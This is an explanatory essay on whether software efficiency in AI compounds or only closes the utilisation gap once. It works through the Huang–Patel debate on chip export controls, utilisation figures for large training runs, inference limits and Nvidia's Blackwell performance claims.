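# Can software efficiency gains in AI compound, or do they only close the gap to peak hardware performance once?

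## The question, and the two kinds of efficiency behind it

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second, and "compute" means the total number of operations. Advanced chips are scarce, but software can get more out of a fixed number of them in two ways. Programmers can get each chip to run closer to the speed on its specification sheet, or researchers can find a method that reaches the same result with fewer operations. The first kind of gain stops at 100% of the rated speed. People disagree about whether the second kind stops anywhere near today's level. This matters for policy because American limits on chip sales to China become much less effective if software can make up for the missing chips.

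US export rules restrict the sale of certain advanced chips to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a group of countries under US arms embargo, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, the rules have also required a licence for chips in data centres that provide such companies with "significant" computing power remotely, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

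### Huang and Patel, April 2026

In mid-April 2026, in the episode *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent more than half an hour arguing about those limits with Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips. Patel first said that he had no settled view and would play devil's advocate. He began with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced a few days earlier and withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Patel asked whether it would threaten the United States if Chinese developers had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it.

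Huang gave several answers, among them that China could combine more of its older chips. He also argued that most advances in AI came from algorithms and not from raw hardware. Moore's law, the long-run tendency of chipmakers to fit more transistors onto a chip, now yields gains of about 25% a year, he said, while great computer science can yield 10x. His examples were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, and newer versions of attention, the step in which a model relates the pieces of a text to one another. By his count, China has half of the world's AI researchers, so he saw it as strong in the area that matters more, and he said the chip shortage had only pushed its best people towards cleverer algorithms.

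At 25% a year, hardware takes a little over ten years to improve tenfold. Huang gave no period for his 10x when he was talking about China. Earlier in the interview, discussing Google's rival chips, he spoke of changing the algorithm "every single year" to get leaps of 10x or 100x. His claim about computer science could therefore mean a one-time tenfold gain or a tenfold gain every year, which would compound to 1,000-fold after three years. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would be in a very different position in the two cases, though in both much depends on what the leader does meanwhile.

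Patel replied that compute was still the bottleneck. He said American labs name it as their main constraint, and so do the founder of DeepSeek and the leadership of Qwen, two of China's best-known model developers. He cited estimates that China has about a tenth of the FLOPs of the United States, because its factories cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits. (Separate export controls cover those machines.) He granted that China could eventually train a Mythos, but he worried about who would get there first and who could run more copies, since a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Having many able researchers did not reassure him either, because compute makes researchers productive.

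The two men also disagreed about what compute does. Huang thought China needs a certain amount to reach the capabilities Patel feared, and that it already has that amount. Patel thought there is no such threshold, and that any extra compute trains a somewhat better model or runs somewhat more copies of it. This difference explains most of the misunderstanding between them in the interview. Both men argued from memory. Patel did not quote the Chinese founders he mentioned or say whose estimates he was using, and Huang at one point said the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else, a far wider gap than Patel had proposed.

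In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) points out that Huang seems to contradict himself when he says both that China has all the compute it needs and that its researchers invent workarounds because they are "limited in compute". Huang could answer that a country may have enough chips for one large model but too few for everything else it wants to do, but he would then be conceding Patel's point about the margin.

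ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* raises a harder problem for Jensen Huang, because it points out that algorithmic innovation itself requires compute. Researchers test new methods by training models, and a team with fewer chips runs fewer or smaller trials. If so, researchers cannot simply replace chips, and neither side of the interview offered evidence on how far they can.

Huang's argument also leaves out that good algorithms help everyone who uses them, including American developers. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits mixture-of-experts models, one of Huang's own examples, to Google, which has plenty of chips. Software can close a hardware gap only if the follower's methods improve faster than the leader's or the leader wastes some of its advantage.

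Huang had money at stake. He held 3.61% of Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026). He had also lobbied for months before Washington agreed in January 2026 to consider licences for some sales to China case by case, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its older Hopper generation to Chinese customers. Huang resigned on 12 November, and five days later the company said it had stopped shipping them. If China can do without Nvidia's chips, selling them does little harm, so the claim about algorithms suited his business. Mowshowitz, who owns Nvidia shares himself, thought Huang was "doubtless" promoting his own financial interests.

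None of that makes the 10x figure wrong, but it needs support from someone who doesn't sell chips. Anson Ho provides some in an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, where he estimates that AI training software improves around tenfold a year. His 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he counts better training data as software, which Huang may not have included when he spoke of algorithms. A large yearly figure is therefore defensible but very uncertain.

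### Training, inference and number formats

Training produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Patel was talking about training when he worried about who would reach Mythos first, and about inference when he worried about a million hackers.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers refine the model using examples of good answers, human ratings, or problems whose solutions a program can check.

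A number format is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, commonly 32, 16, 8 or 4. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but it also reduces the amount of data to move and allows more operations per second. A chip can therefore have a different top speed for each format it supports. Peak performance is the maximum FLOP/s listed in a chip's specification for a stated format.

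Real programs never reach the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, for results from other chips, or for someone to restart a failed machine. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) measures how close a program comes. It is the number of operations the model logically needs, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. If a program repeats some calculations to save memory, the repeats don't count. From here on, "utilisation" means MFU.

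### One equation, five factors

There is an obvious objection to Huang. Tuning software to a given chip cannot produce an exponential that goes on growing, because the chip will never do more than 100% of its peak. The objection is sound, and Huang may still be right, since it applies to only one factor in a product of five:

effective compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

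The first four factors multiply to give the number of operations in a training run, which is its physical compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method and its data need to reach a given capability. It has no unit, so a reference method is given the value 1, and a method that reaches the same capability with half the operations scores 2. That score is the method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the improvement. Effective compute is a standard notion, which Epoch AI defines as the efficiency gain multiplied by training compute. The longer equation here splits training compute into its four factors.

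| Factor | What raises it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Buying, making or renting more | Money, factories, export controls |
| Peak FLOP/s | New chip designs, finer manufacturing, formats with fewer bits | The hardware: a faster format helps only if the chip supports it |
| Utilisation | Better code, better links between chips | 100%, by definition |
| Time | Longer runs | Rivals and newer methods, which do not wait |
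| Algorithmic efficiency | Better methods, better data | No close limit known |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and runs them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation using the reference method. The physical compute is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The reference method scores 1, so the effective compute is the same.

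Three engineers at this company each find a way to double efficiency. Anna rewrites the code so that the chips wait less, which raises utilisation from 40% to 80%. Ben moves the calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers without hurting the model, and these chips have twice the peak speed at 8 bits. Carla finds a training method that needs half as many operations. Any one of these changes raises effective compute to about 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a manager who looks only at the bill could not tell them apart.

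When the manager asks for another doubling, Anna can't deliver it. Going from 80% of peak to 100% would gain only a factor of 1.25, and nobody reaches 100%. Ben needs a chip with a faster 4-bit mode and a model that tolerates such low precision. Carla may or may not have another idea, but her factor has no upper limit by definition.

So one person can say that efficiency can improve by at most a factor of 2.5, another can say that it grows tenfold a year, and both can be right. The first person is talking about utilisation, which at 40% leaves a utilisation gap of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and the second is talking about algorithms. The factors are also easy to mix up. If Ben's colleagues measure his 8-bit run against the old 16-bit peak, they will credit his gain to utilisation, and with good enough code they could report a utilisation above 100%.

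Huang's 10x is easier to understand if we separate the two kinds of efficiency. Better utilisation alone could provide a tenfold gain only to someone who started at 10% or less, and only once. His two examples from the China argument, mixture-of-experts models and better attention, mostly reduce the number of operations a model needs, so they count as algorithmic efficiency. Elsewhere in the interview, he credited new kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) and moving some calculations into the network that links the chips, both of which help a system get more out of its hardware. He called all of this "computer science", so a reader cannot tell from the interview how much of the 10x would be available to a Chinese developer with a fixed set of older chips.

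The equation assumes that each factor can change without affecting the others. ChinaTalk's remark about research is one reason to doubt this, since a cut in the number of chips this year may lower algorithmic efficiency next year. A method's score can also depend on the size of the run. Some changes save little compute in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one, so a developer with more compute gains more from the same idea. Epoch AI takes seriously the possibility that this explains part of the rapid progress researchers have measured. A single score also doesn't show which tasks a method is good at, since a model may match another on mathematics and trail it on everything else.

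To compare two countries, the equation's result for the one with more compute (the leader) is divided by its result for the other (the follower), which gives the gap in effective compute. The hardware gap is the leader's total peak compute divided by the follower's. It would be about 10 by Patel's estimate and about 100 by Huang's remark. Factors the two countries share cancel out, so if they use the same algorithms equally well and run their chips at the same utilisation, the gap in effective compute equals the hardware gap, however fast the algorithms improve.

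To decide between Huang and Patel, we therefore need numbers for the separate factors. The first is utilisation, because the share of peak speed that developers already reach determines how much tuning can still add. The second is whether peak speed rises with new chips and number formats, and for whom, because a higher peak would raise the limit on gains from tuning. The third is how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed, where those reductions come from, and how long they can continue. We can then work out how software affects a hardware gap under export controls, and check the answer against what Chinese developers have built with the chips they had.

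## Measuring how much of a chip's speed is used, and how much is left to gain

Outsiders can often estimate a developer's utilisation, because many developers publish a model's size, the amount of text they trained it on and the chip time they used. The only other number needed is the chip's rated speed.

### The formula, worked through for DeepSeek-V3

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction. It then does about twice as much work again to calculate how each parameter should change. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

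utilisation ≈ (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

Active parameters are the ones that a mixture-of-experts model uses for a given token.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters active for each token. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds, on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that complies with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from DeepSeek itself, the H800 has slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic, neither of which lowers its 16-bit peak. We can therefore use the H100's figure of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s, from *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training*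 (2023). At that speed the chips could have done 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so utilisation was about 35%.

However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was about 17%. The 16-bit figure suggests that perfect code could have made the run 2.9 times as fast, and the 8-bit figure suggests 5.8 times. The true value is somewhere in between, because the run mixed formats. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak and warns that such a figure measures useful speed, not how busy the arithmetic units are. The figures below use the 16-bit peak, as most developers do, unless otherwise stated.

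DeepSeek's own figures are higher than 35%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 38.94% or 43.73%, depending on the method of counting. It also gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, which the formula above again converts to 35%. The published hours and the published speed therefore agree, and the difference must come from what counts as an operation. The short formula leaves out the part of attention in which the model compares tokens with one another. DeepSeek's lower figure counts each token's comparisons with earlier tokens, which are the only ones the model needs, and its higher figure counts comparisons with later tokens as well. (The close match also means that the 2.66 million hours leave almost no room for crashes and restarts.)

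The short formula leaves out attention, whose share of the operations depends on the model and the length of the text. The fuller version in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* adds 12 × layers × attention heads × head size × sequence length to the operations per token. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, which trains on sequences of 8,192 tokens, this adds 12.9 billion operations to 45 billion, making attention 22% of the total. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), which covers small models on Huawei's Ascend chips, the share is 15% for one model and 27% for another. Two companies that report using 35% and 43% of peak speed may therefore be running their chips equally well, if the first used the short formula and the second the fuller one.

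### What the ceiling allows

Suppose a follower uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, while the leader's hardware advantage doubles every year and the leader's own utilisation stays the same. If the follower somehow reaches 100%, its effective compute rises 2.5-fold once. The growing hardware gap cancels this gain in log(2.5)/log(2), or 1.3 years. If the gap triples every year, the gain lasts 0.8 years. By then, the follower is as far behind as it was at the start and can't raise its utilisation any further.

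The practical gain is smaller still. The highest utilisation reported for a large training run in the record below is 55%.

| Improvement in utilisation | Gain | Years gained if the hardware gap doubles yearly | Years gained if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 100% | 2.5x | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 40% to 55% | 1.4x | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20% to 55% | 2.75x | 1.5 | 0.9 |

A developer with poor code can gain more than one with good code, but even in the last row the follower gains about a year and a half. If the leader tunes its software too, the follower gains less.

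### How code can still get thousands of times faster

Software changes alone have produced enormous speed-ups despite this ceiling. The best-known example is in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), in which Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). Their first program, written in Python, took about seven hours. They rewrote it in a faster language, spread the work across all the processor's cores, arranged the data to fit in fast memory and used instructions that handle several numbers at once. The final version took less than half a second, which is more than 60,000 times faster.

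That final version ran at about 40% of the machine's peak, so the Python version must have used less than 0.001% of it. The gain was so large because the Python version was so inefficient. The tuned program can be sped up by at most another factor of 2.5.

Anthropic tests its models by asking them to speed up code that trains a small language model. In 2026 the speedup reached about 52x over the unmodified code. Since no program can exceed 100% of peak, the original code ran at no more than about 1.9% of peak, unless the model also found a way to do fewer operations. Code that already runs at 40% of peak can speed up by at most 2.5x without reducing the number of operations.

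SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes an even bigger jump on a real AI chip. Its InferenceX benchmark tracks how many tokens a chip delivers as software improves. On AMD's MI355X, the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro became 110.5 times as fast in 26 days, after 31 sets of code changes and no change to the chip. But the starting point was "first light", when the model had only just started to work on that chip and produced about 20 tokens per second. One set of changes also stored the model's parameters in 4 bits, so the gain doesn't come from utilisation alone.

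A gain of that size can't happen twice on the same chip, since the starting speed was below 1% of the final limit. SemiAnalysis repeatedly sees large gains in the weeks after a model's release, which is consistent with new models needing new kernels that are slow at first. The speed of any one model on any one chip has to level off. Engineers who start from good code already see much smaller gains, as in Huawei's work on its own chips.

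### What large training runs have achieved

*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a model with 135 billion parameters on 8,192 of its Ascend chips. Utilisation was about 43% after the engineers had settled how to divide the work. They raised it to just over 52% by merging small operations into larger kernels, so that data made fewer trips to memory, and by overlapping calculation with communication. This is a relative gain of about 21%, or 1.21x, which is far below 110x. The paper calls it a 9% relative improvement, but nine is the increase in percentage points.

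Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so every token uses all its parameters. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports only 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips, even though Huawei used simulations to choose a model shape that suited Ascend's arithmetic, memory and network speeds. Ascend's utilisation is therefore within the range that developers report for Nvidia's chips, at least in runs that Huawei managed itself. Ascend's disadvantage in the effective-compute equation must come mainly from the other hardware factors.

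The newest large run in this record is less efficient. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the American company Reflection describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Utilisation was 21% when the run was going smoothly and averaged 18% over the steps it executed.

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
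|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | about 12,000 Nvidia chips | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 39–44% |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | 2025 | 8,192 Ascend | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 2025 | about 6,000 Ascend | 30% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |
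| Beam (Reflection) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 18–21% |

Utilisation varies by more than 2x across the whole table. GPT-3's 21% (a figure that Google's researchers calculated later) and Beam's 21% are both well under half of MegaScale's 55%. Some people say that utilisation varied by less than 2x in six years, which is true of a selection of well-known results between 2019, when Nvidia's Megatron-LM software reached 30% on a single chip, and 2025. The wider range isn't evidence of steady growth from tuning, because utilisation roughly doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM and has since gone up and down with no clear trend.

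These figures also mix different ways of counting, and companies may prefer to publish their good results. Beam's figure looks particularly low partly because Reflection trained mostly with 16-bit numbers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports 858 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip on the closely related B300, with a model of 1.2 trillion parameters. That is about 38% of the 16-bit peak that Reflection used, almost twice Beam's figure. But that run used 8-bit numbers for much of the work, and its result is about 19% of the 8-bit peak.

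### Where the rest of the speed goes

Some of the speed is lost in coordinating thousands of chips. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split its layers across several, as stages of a pipeline, and send small portions of text from one stage to the next. Some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With *p* stages and *n* portions, the idle share is (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *n*). *Pangu Ultra* used eight stages, and its idle share of about 30% corresponds to 16 portions (7/23). The engineers then gave each chip six small slices of the model instead of one large block, which shortened the wait at each end and cut the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8%.

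DeepSeek had the same problem. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step are idle pipeline time. DeepSeek also reserved up to 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data, which left fewer for calculation. Communication and calculation compete for the same hardware, so doing both at once can slow the calculations. Tao and colleagues found that this slowdown can exceed the time saved by overlapping them.

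Limited memory can also slow training, which has to keep many intermediate results until the model updates its parameters. If they don't all fit, the chip can delete some and recalculate them later. In a controlled test by Tao and colleagues, recalculating the results of every block of the model reduced peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

Machine failures also waste time. Beam's pre-training run had to recover 103 times in 21.9 days, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. After an interruption, the first step took a median of 9.7 minutes to complete, and the run typically needed 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal utilisation. In 19 cases it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Overall, 77% of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Reflection fixed many of the causes before the last fifth of the run, where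 the share rose to 92%, so some of this loss was avoidable.

Utilisation over a whole run can therefore be much lower than the figure for a good hour. The formula gives about 13% for Beam's full run of 23.8 trillion tokens over 21.9 days, or 14% if we exclude the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. It gave 35% for DeepSeek-V3. So a company with the best hardware can have more unused speed than one with export-grade chips, though this doesn't prove that Reflection's engineers are worse, because its newer chips have a much higher peak speed. If both companies reached 55%, Reflection's training would run about four times as fast as it does now, and DeepSeek's about 1.6 times as fast.

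A realistic ceiling for a large run is probably about 55 to 60% of peak speed. ByteDance's 55% and Huawei's 52% come from careful work on large clusters, and the cloud company CoreWeave also reports more than 50% on Nvidia's Hopper chips. The best code for single operations reaches about 75% on one chip, but a complete run also spends time on communication between chips, less efficient operations and recovery from failures.

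### Why tuning often only keeps utilisation level

Utilisation has stayed flat even though engineers have done a great deal of work to improve their code. Much of that work went into keeping utilisation from falling as chips got faster and clusters got bigger.

The first version of FlashAttention, a widely used family of kernels for the attention step, reached 25 to 40% of peak speed on Nvidia's A100 in 2022. FlashAttention-2 raised this to as much as 73% in 2023. But the same code reached only about 35% on the newer H100, which has 3.2 times the A100's peak speed and needs different programming to approach it. FlashAttention-3 brought the figure back up to 75% in 2024, and by 2026 FlashAttention-4 had reached about 71% on the next generation, Blackwell. Each rewrite was much faster than the old code on the new chip, but this improvement doesn't show in the best results for each generation,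 which were 73%, 75% and about 71%.

Even small differences between chips can matter. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) tested a 4-bit variant of this code on a B300 with 148 processing units. The original settings launched 152 workers, so four had to run in a second round, which left most of the chip idle. With 148 workers, speed rose from 1,664 to 2,212 trillion FLOP/s, a gain of 33% with no change in accuracy. Software alone produced this gain on the same chip, by correcting a poor fit between the settings and the hardware.

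Chips are hard to use fully partly because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an A100 has to do about 153 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, and an H100 about 295, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025). Huawei's older Ascend 910A needs about 213. Code that did 200 operations per byte could run at full speed on the A100 but would leave about a third of the H100's arithmetic capacity idle.

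Enlarging a cluster can also lower utilisation. If Huawei had doubled its number of chips by running twice as many copies of the pipeline on the same total batch of text, each copy would have received 8 portions instead of 16. The idle share with the six-slice arrangement would have risen from 6.8% to about 13%, and the engineers would have needed a further improvement to return to the old utilisation.

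There are two fair ways to measure progress from tuning, and they give very different answers. If the chip and the model stay fixed, the gain can be perhaps 20x over hurried first code and a few-fold over code that already works reasonably well. If we compare each year's best runs on each year's best chips, the gain is close to zero. The fixed-chip comparison is often the relevant one for a follower under export controls, since it may have to use the same hardware for years. Its engineers get more time to tune for a stable target, while the leader's engineers have to start again with each new chip generation. DeepSeek, for instance, restricted each token to experts on at most four machines because the H800's links were slow, and it reached about the same utilisation as Meta did with unrestricted H100s. This advantage is useful but limited, because tuning can't push a chip past its peak speed.

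### Inference and the roofline

Utilisation is often much lower in inference. This also affects training, because developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for successful attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that in this stage of Beam's training, Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that updated the model, so about four-fifths of the chips were doing inference.

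A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory again for every token. The roofline calculation shows whether arithmetic or memory sets the pace:

maximum speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second. On a graph, the limit it places on the chip's speed rises with the number of operations per byte, then flattens at the chip's peak, like the outline of a roof.

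With 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a chip decoding a single answer does about one operation per byte. An H100 needs 295 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. It can do this by processing about 295 tokens at once, because it then uses each parameter 295 times after fetching it once. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives the same token threshold for 8-bit numbers, because halving the number of bits doubles both the chip's peak speed and the operations it does per byte.

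Prefill passes this threshold, since even a 1,024-token prompt supplies more than enough work. Decoding doesn't, unless the operator combines many users' requests in a batch. In the example from *How fast can an LLM go?*, two H100s run a model with about 70 billion parameters in 8 bits. With one user, they fetch about 70 gigabytes for every token, which takes 10.4 milliseconds, and utilisation is about 0.3% of the 8-bit peak. With 64 users, each step takes 12.7 milliseconds but produces 64 tokens, so utilisation rises to about 18%.

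Batching therefore recovers a factor of more than 50 in this example, but memory limits how far it can go. For each request, the chip must also store and fetch data about the text so far, called the key-value cache. At the example's average length of 1,536 tokens, the cache needs a quarter of a gigabyte per request. Two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory in total, which about 360 requests would fill. The roofline limit on utilisation would then be a little over 50%, and each user would wait more than twice as long for each token as a user with sole use of the chips.

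Longer texts make this much worse because the users don't share their caches. If each text were ten times as long, the two chips could hold only about 36 requests, and even with unlimited space, utilisation could not rise much above a tenth of the peak. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for AI systems, includes the same effect, in which the cache dominates at large batch sizes and throughput stops growing.

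Most of the benchmark results in *How fast can an LLM go?* are between 20% and 50% of the roofline limit, which in theory leaves room for a speedup of two to five times. But the paper's guess is that better software could add only single or low double-digit percentages under the same assumptions, because the limit ignores communication between chips and no chip quite reaches its datasheet speed. The benchmark results alone don't show which estimate is closer.

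Engineers can also change what the model does in each step. DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts the token after next, and the main model checks this prediction while it is already using the parameters. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, the main model accepts 80 to 90% of these predictions, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. But communication between chips sets a limit that tuning cannot remove. The paper calculates that when DeepSeek spreads the experts over many chips connected by its 400-gigabit links, the time spent sending tokens back and forth limits each user to 67 tokens per second, even if computation adds no delay.

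SemiAnalysis therefore suggests that the share of memory bandwidth in use is often a fairer measure of decoding than the share of peak FLOP/s. Counting FLOP/s can give a badly wrong answer to Patel's question about who can run a million copies of a dangerous model if one country's chips have much better memory or links than the other's. A low utilisation figure also doesn't mean that programmers can put all the unused arithmetic capacity to use.

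## Judging whether new number formats, chip designs and systems raise the ceiling

Tuning can't push a chip past its peak speed, but a developer can switch to a chip with a higher peak. Huang argued that most of the improvement in new chips comes from design rather than smaller transistors. If he is right, a country that can't make the smallest transistors could still get most of the improvement by copying the designs. His main evidence was the step from Nvidia's Hopper chips to their successor, Blackwell.

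### What Huang's 50x measures

In his interview with Patel, Huang said that Blackwell is 50 times Hopper, while the transistors improved by "call it 75%" in the three years between them. Transistors therefore account for a factor of 1.75, and 50/1.75 leaves about 29x for number formats, memory, packaging, links between chips and software. (An improvement of 75% in three years is about 20% a year, a little below the 25% he gave for Moore's law.)

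According to Eassa's post on Nvidia's own blog, *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, the GB300 NVL72 system produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper. The system links 72 chips from the improved Blackwell Ultra series. The 50x figure is the largest gain for inference with mixture-of-experts models when users need their tokens quickly, not a general speedup over Hopper. The cost per token fell by up to 35x.

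TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reaches 50x differently, by multiplying a 10x gain in speed per user by a 5x gain in tokens per megawatt. By that calculation, a data centre with a fixed power supply would produce five times as many tokens, and each user would get them ten times as fast. Eassa makes the much stronger claim that the same data centre would produce 50 times as many tokens.

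The best outside check supports the stronger claim as a best case. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model on both generations. (This is Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) At 75 tokens per second per user, the GB200 NVL72, an earlier 72-chip Blackwell system, reached up to 55 times the H100's performance. The GB300 version reached up to 65 times when both systems used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when it used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit. The benchmark's code is open, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the test, but Nvidia lent the machines and its engineers helped tune them.

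The ratio is so large because of the speed at which the test compares the two systems. An operator can serve each user faster only by serving fewer users. In one configuration in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Every system has a maximum speed near which its output falls towards zero, so the ratio between Blackwell and Hopper grows without limit as the test speed approaches Hopper's maximum. The 55x applies at 75 tokens per second, but Patel and colleagues found that a middling commercial provider of the DeepSeek model served it at about 35.

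The gain also depends on which model is run. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports a GB300 advantage over Hopper of up to 25x per watt for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20x for GLM5.1 and 10x for Kimi K2.6. Dividing out the 1.75x from transistors leaves about 14x, 11x and 6x for everything else, well below the 29x implied by Huang's figure.

The gain is much smaller in training, where arithmetic usually limits speed. The speed that Tao and colleagues reported for the B300 implies a 16-bit peak of about 2,260 trillion FLOP/s, which is 2.3 times the H100's. Nvidia also promises a smaller gain in training than in inference for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Eassa says Rubin will deliver up to 10 times Blackwell's inference output per megawatt and will need a quarter as many chips to train a large mixture-of-experts model. A 50x gain in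 inference is therefore little help in predicting who could train a model like Mythos first.

### Splitting the 50x into its sources

We can roughly estimate where the 50x comes from. According to SemiAnalysis, a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips has 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or 8 per chip. The H100 has about 3.35, which we infer from the 295 operations per byte it needs to reach its peak. Memory bandwidth therefore contributes about 2.4x. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers contributes about 1.5x, the ratio of the 100x result to the 65x result.

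Linking more chips together can further increase the output of each chip. Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell chips in the 72-chip GB200 system with those in eight-chip servers. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the larger system produced slightly less than three times as many tokens. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage had almost disappeared.

Multiplying these factors by the transistor gain gives 1.75 × 2.4 × 1.5 × 3, or about 19. The remaining 2.6x would have to come from software and other design changes. This is plausible, since Eassa reports that Nvidia's software updates alone made the GB200 system up to five times as fast at low-latency work in four months.

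This split is rough. The tests behind the factors ran at different speeds per user, and the factors interact. For example, finer transistors also help raise the chip's speed at each number format. The 50x gain is per megawatt, while the memory and linking figures are per chip, and newer chips draw more power. Still, the split is good enough to ask which of these gains engineers could repeat.

### Number formats

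Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, which gave an 8x speedup if each halving doubles a chip's speed. No format can be smaller than one bit, which allows only two values, so only two halvings remain. At the same rate, they can give at most another 4x.

The doubling rule is only an approximation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors. They assume that this count grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. By that rule, a 1-bit multiplier would be 16 times smaller than a 4-bit one. But a chip also has to store and move numbers, and that work shrinks only in proportion to the number of bits. Nvidia can also speed up a format by devoting more of the chip to it. According to Eassa, Blackwell Ultra is 1.5 times as fast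 at 4 bits as the original Blackwell.

A smaller format only helps if the model stays as good. If a 4-bit training run needs 20% more tokens than an 8-bit run to reach the same quality, the gain falls from 2x to 2/1.2, or about 1.7x. If it needs twice as many tokens, there is no gain. Developers of large models have been slower to adopt small formats than chipmakers were to offer them. DeepSeek trained V3 partly in 8 bits, and Reflection trained Beam mostly in 16 bits in 2026, on chips that support 4-bit training. A developer who trains in 16 bits could in theory gain 4x by moving to 4 bits, if the quality holds up.

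### Specialised circuits and sparsity

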